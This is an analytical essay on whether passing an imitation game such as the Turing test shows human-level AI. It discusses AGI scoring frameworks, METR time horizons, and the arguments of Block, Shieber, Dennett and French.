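*A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. It takes its ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The table gives the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

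| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in the two domains that matter most in a typed exam. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and sticking to an earlier correction. Judges have almost no chance of noticing this gap in a five-minute chat, because the whole conversation stays in the model's context window.

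GPT-5's score would hardly change if the framework left out vision and hearing, which someone might argue it should, since nobody thinks that blind or deaf people lack general intelligence. Without those two domains, GPT-5 would have 47 points out of 80, or 59%, so perception explains little of its shortfall.

The memory score is harder to dismiss. A person with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories either. Most people would still call that person intelligent but wouldn't expect them to learn a new job, and learning new jobs is a large part of what forecasters mean by human-level AI. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information across sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever its total. On this view, equal weighting overrates GPT-5 because it treats memory as one item on a checklist. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*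 (2025) also criticises the simple average. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 to 0.

So the 57% doesn't mean "57% of a person". The framework lists abilities that educated people often have, and a particular educated person might well lack a few of them. The counterexample depends instead on the zero for an ability that nearly everyone has. The list of domains is also hard to rig, because, as Aguilera Briones notes, psychologists' theory fixed it in advance, so nobody can drop the domains that a favoured system fails.

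*A Definition of AGI* doesn't score Llama 3.1 405B, but the model handles only text, so it would lose all 20 points for vision and hearing. If it also got zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did, it could score at most 70. The objection about blind and deaf people is stronger here, because two-thirds of the 30 missing points are for perception. Llama is therefore a weaker counterexample than GPT-5, unless the definition of human-level AI explicitly includes seeing and hearing.

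### Work that takes hours

METR measures how long a task can be before an AI system becomes unlikely to finish it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the expert needed. One way to write the curve is:

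P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can keep working.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An October 2026 critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, puts GPT-4's horizon at only 4 minutes. It finds that the time an expert needs for a task is a good guide to how hard the task is for AI, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, well below GPT-5's estimated horizon.

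The human baseline is demanding because the experts were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. Most people couldn't do a two-hour programming task in two weeks, so GPT-5 is far better than a typical adult at this kind of work. The experts sometimes failed too, and METR averages only their successful attempts. The time horizon therefore supports the counterexample only if human-level AI has to match specialists at their own work.

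The evidence is less exact for GPT-4.5, which won 73% of its five-minute games. In METR's pre-release tests, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*, it did better than GPT-4o but worse than two earlier models, OpenAI's o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, the successor to o1, so GPT-4.5's was presumably well below that. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that it solved 38% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 32.6% of those in SWE-Lancer Diamond, two sets of programming tasks from real software projects. People had already completed these tasks, though no single programmer had done all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rated the risk from the model's autonomy as "Low", the lowest of four levels.

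Programming is also only one occupation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

That agent had never passed a Turing test, so the figure is only indirect evidence about GPT-5. GPT-5 had been out for about two months, and it would be surprising if its chat version had beaten the best agent available. But the index sets a high standard, since few people could do professional work outside their own trade. The figure is good evidence that AI in 2025 couldn't replace the freelance workforce as a whole, but poor evidence that it was less capable than any one freelancer.

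### Which Turing tests are too easy?

These shortfalls show that a system can pass a five- or 15-minute three-party test with lay judges without being human-level AI, on any definition that requires lasting memory or a professional's competence at long tasks. The same is true of any easier test, because GPT-5 would presumably pass that too.

These weaknesses don't show that the two-hour tests in the strong AGI question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet are too easy, or that Barnett's test with expert judges and expert foils is. Nobody knows whether GPT-5 would have passed any of these tests, and if it would have failed, its weaknesses are not evidence against them. Jones and Bergen also leave this open, and suggest that tests lasting an hour or more, or judges with expertise in AI or psychology, might be more demanding.

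Someone who trusts the Turing test can therefore accept everything so far and argue, without contradiction, that five minutes is too short for the test. But they then can't treat the 2025 results as a sign that human-level AI has arrived, as some people have.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

The counterexample fails if GPT-5 was human-level. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are human-level. The four work at UC San Diego, in philosophy, data science, linguistics and computer science. One of them is Leon Bergen, who is not the Ben Bergen who worked on the Turing-test experiments.

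According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson, they start with what general intelligence doesn't require. It needn't be perfect, since people make mistakes and have false memories. It needn't cover everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It needn't work like a human brain or come with a body, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Chen sums up the conclusion this way: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (An LLM is a large language model.)

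They then judge the models by three levels of evidence. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the best language models have reached the first two.

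This argument is better than GPT-5's score of 57% may make it seem. Any individual would fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but we don't conclude that individuals lack general intelligence. If we are comparing a machine with a single person, it seems unfair to require it to match a whole workforce.

But the argument gives little support to the claim that a system that passes a Turing test must have human-level AI. Chen and colleagues treat the test as only the lowest level of evidence, and they also rely on higher levels, such as olympiad results, which they wouldn't need if passing were sufficient. GPT-4.5 passed in early 2025, months before any language model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so by their scheme it could pass without having reached the second level.

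Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had already claimed that earlier models were AGI. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers are vastly faster. This analogy defines AGI by the kind of machine, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do most jobs would still have to ask how good the machine is.

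Most of the published replies attack the definition or the inference from behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. (Marcus is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*.) They think current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and need people to set up and check their work.

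They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently. This example is useful because the difference in process led to a difference in behaviour, which a harder test could detect. Their other example, the program Eugene Goostman, is less convincing. They cite it to show that machines can game the Turing test, but it fooled only a third of its judges, and GPT-4.5 did far better under stricter conditions.

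Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we know how language models generate text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without our having to assume they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any program could meet this requirement, since everything a program does comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, the same rule would also seem to imply that humans aren't intelligent. Leon Bergen denies that we understand why language models succeed.

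Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, roughly the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. That may be right, but the milestones that forecasters care about concern what machines can do, so a machine that did every job without thinking would still meet them.

*Turing cycles* (2026) comes closest to identifying the real difficulty. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", but argues that the bigger problem is the question of whether a system has human-level intelligence. Such intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

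The puzzles in the ARC-AGI series show how this works. Each puzzle presents a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The designers of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) deliberately looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the next version, they tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 people without special training and made sure that people could solve every one, in about 300 seconds on average. (This doesn't mean that each person could solve all of them.)

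Suppose an AI writes good essays and solves olympiad problems but fails most of these puzzles. It falls short if human-level AI means AI that can do whatever people can do. Chen and colleagues can reply that people have gaps too. An octopus controls its eight arms independently and we can't, but nobody counts that against human intelligence. Because the dispute is over the definition, test scores alone may not settle whether the AI is human-level.

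People assumed that a machine able to pass the Turing test would also be able to do things like remember yesterday's conversation and finish a day's work. The 2025 models passed short tests without these abilities, so the assumption was wrong for tests of that length. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, and notes that GPT-4.5's pass barely made the news. This is partly right, but people already expected these abilities before GPT-4.5 passed.

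### Newer models

The systems that passed are now well behind the best ones. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, so within a year the best models seem to have come close to the limit of what those tasks can measure.

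Language models have also produced correct proofs for some open problems in mathematics, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute these successes mostly to a rapid search through existing techniques, and point out that some of Erdős's problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. Still, few educated adults could have solved them by any method.

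But a long time horizon doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary professional work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when METR graded their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Even in software, an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by someone who already knows the project.

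Today's best models may already be human-level, or close to it, if that means matching an individual educated adult. The ability to complete long software tasks wouldn't be enough to show that a model is human-level if the definition requires matching professionals across the economy.

The newest model in Jones and Bergen's experiments was GPT-5, so the counterexample has to rest on older models. That is enough to refute the claim that passing a short Turing test entails human-level AI, because later progress doesn't change what GPT-5 could and couldn't do when it passed. But GPT-5's weaknesses don't prove that a newer model that passes has them too.

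## Could any imitation game be hard enough to guarantee human-level AI?

Probably no imitation game could guarantee human-level AI, if that means AI that can do most jobs. Longer games and better judges would make a pass stronger evidence, but a conversation of any practical length would leave too many of the necessary abilities untested. GPT-5's passes show only that short games with lay judges don't guarantee human-level AI. Nobody has run the harder games, so the case against them rests mostly on argument.

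### Thought and ability

People who call the Turing test sufficient may mean that anything that passes must think or understand, or that anything that passes must have human-level ability. Either claim could be true without the other. A six-year-old thinks but couldn't do an adult's job, and a machine could conceivably do every job without understanding any of them. Forecasters need only the claim about ability, because they want to predict when machines will be able to do things.

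The most famous objection to the Turing test therefore matters little here. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The replies look like a fluent speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. His argument rests on the premise that nothing which merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent, which *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) calls an "article of faith". But Searle stipulated that the room's replies are excellent, so a forecaster could accept his whole argument and still expect such programs to take over most office work.

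### The quick-probe assumption

Turing thought that questions and answers could introduce almost any field of human endeavour "that we wish to include". He wanted to leave some out, so that a machine wouldn't be penalised for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explicitly assumed that nothing could win an unrestricted imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He called this the "quick-probe assumption". A quick probe is a short test that stands in for a long list of things nobody has time to check. Dennett's example was a test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and order a particular French fish dish for lunch.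 None of these makes a city great, but a city that has them all will almost certainly have good hospitals and bookshops too.

Conversation seems a good test for a similar reason. A judge can tell a new joke and ask why it is funny, and a good answer may draw on knowledge of thirst, greed and how wishes work in stories. The judge can also change the subject at any moment, so nobody can prepare for each question individually. Dennett called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber) and defied anyone to improve on it.

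Forecasters can't assume that an AI is human-level because it passed a short imitation game with lay judges. GPT-5 passed one even though it couldn't store new long-term memories. But Dennett would not have counted such a game, because he required skilled judges who could ask whatever they liked. Few of the five-minute games included any question about knowledge or reasoning.

The Loebner Prize's early history suggests that an imitation game restricted to one topic is too easy to guarantee human-level AI. The first contest, in 1991, limited each program to a single topic, and a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest's design prevented any useful outcome. A program that can do almost nothing else can win a restricted game, so winning one is very weak evidence that it could win an unrestricted one.

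A harder game would still leave a gap in the argument, because a system could do "indefinitely many" intelligent things and still lack an important ability, just as the infinite list of even numbers omits three. GPT-5 can write programs, explain jokes and solve mathematics problems it has never seen, and the list has no obvious end. Dennett's assumption may well be true of GPT-5, yet it fails at something nearly every adult can do.

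The assumption also becomes less safe once people aim at the test. Dennett noticed that a small town could get onto his list of great cities by hiring some musicians and athletes, employing a suitable chef and renting a cheap Rembrandt. He couldn't imagine why a town would bother, but chatbot builders have plenty of reasons to aim at the Turing test. *The flawed Turing test*, a LessWrong forum post, applies Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. The post suggests that if an AI built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed a Turing test, it would very likely be intelligent. A pass by a system designed for the test would be much weaker evidence.

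Turing had a similar worry. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 lecture in which he said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a structure chosen in advance would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". Language models fall between the rat-catcher and the purpose-built chatbot. Their developers first trained them to predict text written by people, which is much closer to imitating people than catching rats is, although winning imitation games wasn't the main goal. We should therefore expect their ability to sound human to be more advanced than their other abilities.

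### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass without any intelligence. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers would list them, keep those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store the result in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

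Block's hypothetical machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that both games look brilliant but aren't evidence of his own skill.

Block was attacking the claim that passing guarantees thought, and some philosophers dispute even that argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his machine does process information, which might count as some level of intelligence. The machine poses a simpler problem for forecasters. If somebody built one, it would pass an hour-long test but be unable to continue the conversation after that, let alone do a week's work, so passing would not guarantee human-level ability either.

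Nobody could build one, because the number of possible conversations grows far too quickly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of strings of 100 words is:

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400

Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so a fairer count of possible conversations would include only plausible English. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, which is equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely candidates. That gives 32^100, or about 10^150, conversations of 100 words. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, enough to assign one to each conversation only up to a length of about 53 words.

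The table would have to be much larger for an hour-long test, for which Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings. Drew McDermott calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Shieber accepts this. He agrees that passing can't logically guarantee intelligence, but asks how long a conversation such a machine could sustain in the actual universe. He starts from a deliberately generous limit of 10^200 bits for everything the universe could store. A complete table of conversations doubles in size with each extra bit of conversation, so the longest one it can cover is:

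log₂(10^200) ≈ 664 bits

At five bits per word, that is about 130 words (Shieber rounds up to 140), which people speak in less than a minute. Even a large error in the storage estimate would make little difference. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would cover about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his machine's tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

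Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened the argument by including the time needed to fetch a reply. Most of a universe-sized memory would be billions of light years away, so the machine has to be small enough for signals to cross it during the conversation. That cuts the longest conversation it could handle from about 37 seconds to 27, and the result no longer depends on the size or age of the universe. At a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a ball of memory a mile in radius could handle less than six seconds of conversation, or about 19 words.

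### What remains after Block's machine

A machine without a complete table could still pass if it had replies for some conversations and got lucky with the judge's questions. Shieber addresses this by comparing the test to an interactive proof, a computer science procedure in which a verifier tests a claim by asking unpredictable questions. The chance that every correct answer is luck shrinks quickly as the judge asks more questions.

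Say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Judges try k conversations drawn at random, and it does well in more than three-quarters of them. If it lacked the general capacity, the probability of this would be less than:

e^(−k/16)

This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Judges can therefore learn from a modest sample that a machine could handle conversations they never had with it.

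The weak point is the phrase "drawn at random". Real judges mostly make small talk, so a thousand successes show a general capacity for small talk. Shieber notes that judges who adapt their questions to earlier answers could do better than random sampling, though this is true only of judges who know where to look. But no method of sampling conversations can reveal a failure that appears only outside them.

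Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved that passing is sufficient, and he allows that another argument might succeed. Block himself mentions a more practical design that combines a relatively small store of conversations with some tricks like ELIZA's. The machine wouldn't need to be perfect, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble.

Language models are neither of these machines. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, enough to store a complete table of conversations eight or nine words long. Llama did about as well as people in 15-minute conversations, so it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. By Shieber's standard, that counts in favour of its intelligence.

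Yet the argument from physics rules out only a counterexample that nobody could build. GPT-5 is presumably not a lookup table, but it is still a counterexample for short games. It falls short of human-level AI because it lacks particular abilities, whether or not its answers come from a simple trick.

### What a two-hour conversation can't sample

Even if the judges were as good as Dennett could wish and each had two hours with every candidate, they couldn't observe some of what people do.

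Text-based imitation games deliberately leave out physical skill. French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that text questions can reveal even physical differences between candidates, but a question that reveals a candidate has no hands does not test whether it could wire a house. The omission is harmless if the definition of human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks. Otherwise, physical skill needs a separate test, such as the model car task in the strong AGI question.

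Long projects are a more serious problem, because nearly every definition based on work includes them. Consider a machine that makes a ruinous mistake in 5% of two-hour stretches of work. An interview made up entirely of such work would expose it only one time in 20, even if the judge never missed a mistake. A two-week project of 80 hours contains 40 of these stretches, and the chance of getting through all of them is:

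0.95^40 ≈ 13%

A person who makes such a mistake in only 0.1% of stretches would finish about 96% of the time. That person would be a reliable colleague and the other would be nearly useless for long projects, but the two would almost always look the same in a single interview.

This simple model treats mistakes as independent and final. People notice many of their mistakes and go back to fix them, and a machine that did the same would finish more often than the model predicts. But an afternoon's conversation doesn't show whether a machine can recover from an error it made nine days earlier.

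Learning on the job is also hard to test in a single session. A judge can invent a card game, explain the rules and see whether the candidate plays sensibly ten minutes later. A language model may do this well because the explanation is still in its context window. An employer also needs to know whether someone will remember in March what a colleague showed them in January. Judges could test this by returning after a few weeks, but neither the bet's rules nor the Metaculus questions require a second session.

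An imitation game also measures the machine only up to the limits of the human foil's knowledge. If a judge asks how to size the gas pipe for a boiler, a foil who teaches history will probably say that they have no idea. The machine can say the same without hurting its chances, and this may be the safer reply even if it knows the answer. Matching an ordinary foil therefore doesn't show whether the machine could do the hundreds of occupations that person never learned.

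Using several foils helps less than one might expect, because the bet's rules let the machine invent a life history. If the three foils are a nurse, a lawyer and an electrician, the machine can pose as a bookkeeper and needs to be convincing only in that occupation. Barnett's test makes this harder by requiring foils who are experts on how AI fails, but a machine can talk like an AI researcher without knowing anything about nursing.

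How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. Chen and colleagues compare AI with an individual person, so a test needs to cover only one person's range of abilities. A long test with skilled judges would come fairly close to checking that range, though it would miss lasting memory and sustained work, which most adults can manage. OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work, and the same test would check only a small part of that.

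### Judges who miss what is there

Even where conversation can reveal a weakness, the judge has to ask about it and recognise a bad answer. Hayes and Ford's 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful* compares the imitation game to an experiment designed to detect the absence of a difference, a mistake psychology students learn to avoid. An experimenter who finds no difference may not have looked hard enough, and there is no rule for how hard is enough.

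If a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge didn't ask questions that would have revealed that it isn't. To rule out the second possibility, the organisers would need to know which questions reveal a lack of intelligence, and that requires a view about what intelligence is. Much of the game's appeal was that it avoided that debate.

The questions that expose an impostor also change. Hayes and Ford illustrate this with Turing's game between a man and a woman. Research at the time suggested that American women used more colour words than men, such as "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would just say "red". A judge who knew this could use it as a clue until male players learned the words, and would then need a new one. Hayes and Ford conclude that the game has no stable endpoint. Similarly, judges at the Loebner contest instantly recognised some programs because they resembled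 ELIZA.

Some judges at the same contest also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs. In a three-party game, that mistake makes the machine win, whatever its own abilities. Block concluded from such cases that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its interrogators are. Its ability to do an accountant's job can't depend on their gullibility either.

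Adding judges only partly solves the problem. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of finding a machine's missing ability, ten judges will all miss it about 35% of the time, and 50 will all miss it about 0.5% of the time. But 50 judges are no better than one if none of them thinks of the right question. Adding judges also doesn't help if they share a mistaken assumption. Most of the Finnish judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong, and recruiting more people with the same belief would have produced more of the same errors.

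Gonçalves thinks Hayes and Ford misread Turing by treating a thought experiment as a practical one. In his view, Turing changed the game from version to version as a concession to his critics, some of whom dismissed chess as a test of intelligence and demanded mastery of language. He may be right about the history, but Hayes and Ford's criticism still applies to the bet and the Metaculus questions, because a forecaster who uses a pass as a milestone needs an experiment that somebody can run.

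### What would make a pass strong evidence?

A pass can fall short of a guarantee and still be strong evidence, provided that systems below human level would rarely pass. The forecaster who gave a system a 10% chance of being human-level could go only to 25% after a pass, because a lesser system would have passed 30% of the time. If a lesser system would pass just 1% of the time, the result is very different:

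0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) ≈ 91%

Making the test fairer to human-level machines achieves much less. If they were certain to pass but lesser systems still passed 30% of the time, a pass would raise the forecaster's probability of human-level AI to 27%.

Organisers could estimate how often lesser systems pass by including some with known weaknesses. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check that their judges were paying attention. A model with a known memory problem and a good persona prompt would be a harder check. If judges couldn't find that problem, their failure to find one in a newer system would be little evidence that it had none.

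Outsiders would also have to trust the organisers. Shieber points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person asking the questions, because nobody else can be sure the questions were unpredictable. If the judge keeps to subjects the machine handles well, the transcript can look just like one from an honest pass.

The larger task is to test what a two-hour conversation omits. Judges would have to come from many occupations, each with a human foil from the same occupation, and the machine would have to match every foil rather than choose its own speciality. Candidates would do real work instead of talking about it. The judges would return weeks later to see what the candidates had learned and whether their projects had stayed coherent. If the definition of human-level AI includes physical work, the machine would need a body, or at least control of one.

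By then the verdict of "human" or "machine" adds almost nothing, because an accountant who has checked a month of both candidates' books already knows whether the machine can keep books. The disguise also hides some of the machine's abilities. A machine that finishes the month's accounts in four seconds has to delay its answer, and one that is better at tax law than the foil has to conceal this. Hayes and Ford compare such disguise to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They also complain that an imitation game gives no partial scores, since a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will nearly always lose. Scoring the work directly would show which jobs the machine can do. The Remote Labor Index already compares an AI's projects with a professional's in this way, without requiring the AI to imitate a human.

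The strong AGI question goes partway towards guaranteeing human-level AI, because it tests several other abilities directly. With enough requirements of this kind, meeting them all would guarantee human-level AI by definition, even without the imitation game.

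## Would a human-level AI pass an imitation game?

A human-level AI would not necessarily pass an imitation game. A machine could do most jobs and still be identified as a machine in conversation, because passing requires answering as a person would, and few jobs require that. It could probably learn to pass, or build another system that could, soon after it was developed. Whether it must be able to pass from the start depends on the definition of human-level AI.

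### Turing's concession

Turing observed that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine, but nobody would conclude that the man can't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and lose the game because of it. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it needn't trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays well.

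Turing's reply was enough for his purposes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he never claimed that everything with intelligence like ours would pass the test. But it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to infer that a human-level AI would pass. If no machine has passed by 2035, the reply gives her no reason to think that human-level AI hasn't arrived.

### The Seagull Test

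The cognitive scientist Robert French developed the objection into a full argument in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He agreed with Turing that anything that passes the test must be intelligent, but denied that the test is much use for detecting intelligence in general.

French imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, staying up, because clouds do, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they settle for a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. The philosophers may run any experiment, but they can watch only the screens. The machine passes if they can never tell which is which.

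Anything that passes this test can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. Probably only seagulls would pass, and maybe only seagulls from that island. The philosophers accept that failing doesn't prove something can't fly, so they don't draw the wrong conclusion about the jet overhead, but they also can't use the test to show that it is flying.

### Questions about Flugly

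French compares a seagull's way of flying to the network of unconscious associations that each person builds up over a lifetime. He calls questions that reveal this network "subcognitive". Before the test, the judge tries these questions on a sample of people from the human candidate's culture. During the test, she puts the same questions to both candidates and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

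One version uses word recognition. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The judge gives both candidates a list of words and non-words and compares their recognition times with the sample's. To match them, a machine would need roughly the right strength of association between every pair of concepts, including the steps of baking a cake in the order people carry them out. This version would be hard to run in an ordinary text chat because the judge sees when a message arrives but not how long the candidate took to recognise a word.

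Rating questions are more practical. French's judge asks how plausible, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, a computer company, or air-filled bags for walking on water. She asks the same about "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear, an accountant in an old comedy film, or a glamorous film star. Most people would find "Flugblogs" a terrible name for a cereal, probably because it reminds them of words like "ugh", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" is endearing in a children's story. A machine can't look these words up, and the judge can always invent more.

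The judge can do the same with ordinary words, for example by asking how well dry leaves would work as a hiding place or a pen as a weapon. Children hide in piles of leaves, a fact not found in any dictionary.

French argues that organisers couldn't ban such questions as unfair, because they couldn't separate them clearly from fair ones. Judging how funny a joke is, or how beautiful a line of poetry is, depends on the same associations. In Turing's own sample conversation, a judge asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If the organisers excluded every question like this, they would be left with simple factual ones, such as naming a capital city or giving the number of sides on a triangle.

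In his 2000 paper, French accepts that many intelligent people would fail too, including people from other cultures. A surgeon from Osaka who posed as a Texan would probably lose to a real Texan under this kind of questioning, though nobody would doubt her intelligence. If intelligent people can fail a game that requires them to imitate someone with a different life, a human-level machine can too.

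### What machines learn from human writing

French's stronger claim, that only something that had lived a human life could answer these questions as people do, has held up less well.

The computer scientist Peter Turney challenged this argument in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), using a search engine to count how often words occurred near each other in about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name, he took pages that mentioned both "teddy" and "bear" and checked how many had a capitalised word starting with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". He rated it the same way as a name for a glamorous actress and for a film accountant, and finalised the formulas before running any searches.

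| Question | Matches | Rate | Rating from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flugly as a glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Flugly as an accountant in a film | 4 of 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| Flugly as a teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

The order is the one French expected. The method also rated coconut shells above radios, and radios above banana peels, as musical instruments.

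Turney's program was sometimes right for silly reasons. The single match for the actress came from a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. The program gave a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor a neutral 5 for smell because it found no evidence either way. Turney also checked the answers only with an informal survey. Still, a crude program with no body got several of French's examples roughly right, which makes it hard to maintain that only those who have lived a human life can find the answers. Turney nevertheless agreed with French that an intelligent machine could fail the test.

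French later softened his position. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he suggested that a machine with recordings of everything many people had seen, heard and said might build a network of associations similar enough to ours to pass. He also offered a question about the body. If you put your palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers in turn, the ring fingers won't separate. He thought that somebody had probably described this online, where a program could find it. Yet in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, published the same year, he was still convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because there would always be more questions of this kind.

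Language models have since passed short tests, but the judges hadn't polled people on a list of questions beforehand, as French proposed. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) comes closer to his method by repeating several psychology experiments with 21 language models. In one, models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion or morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, while the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89.

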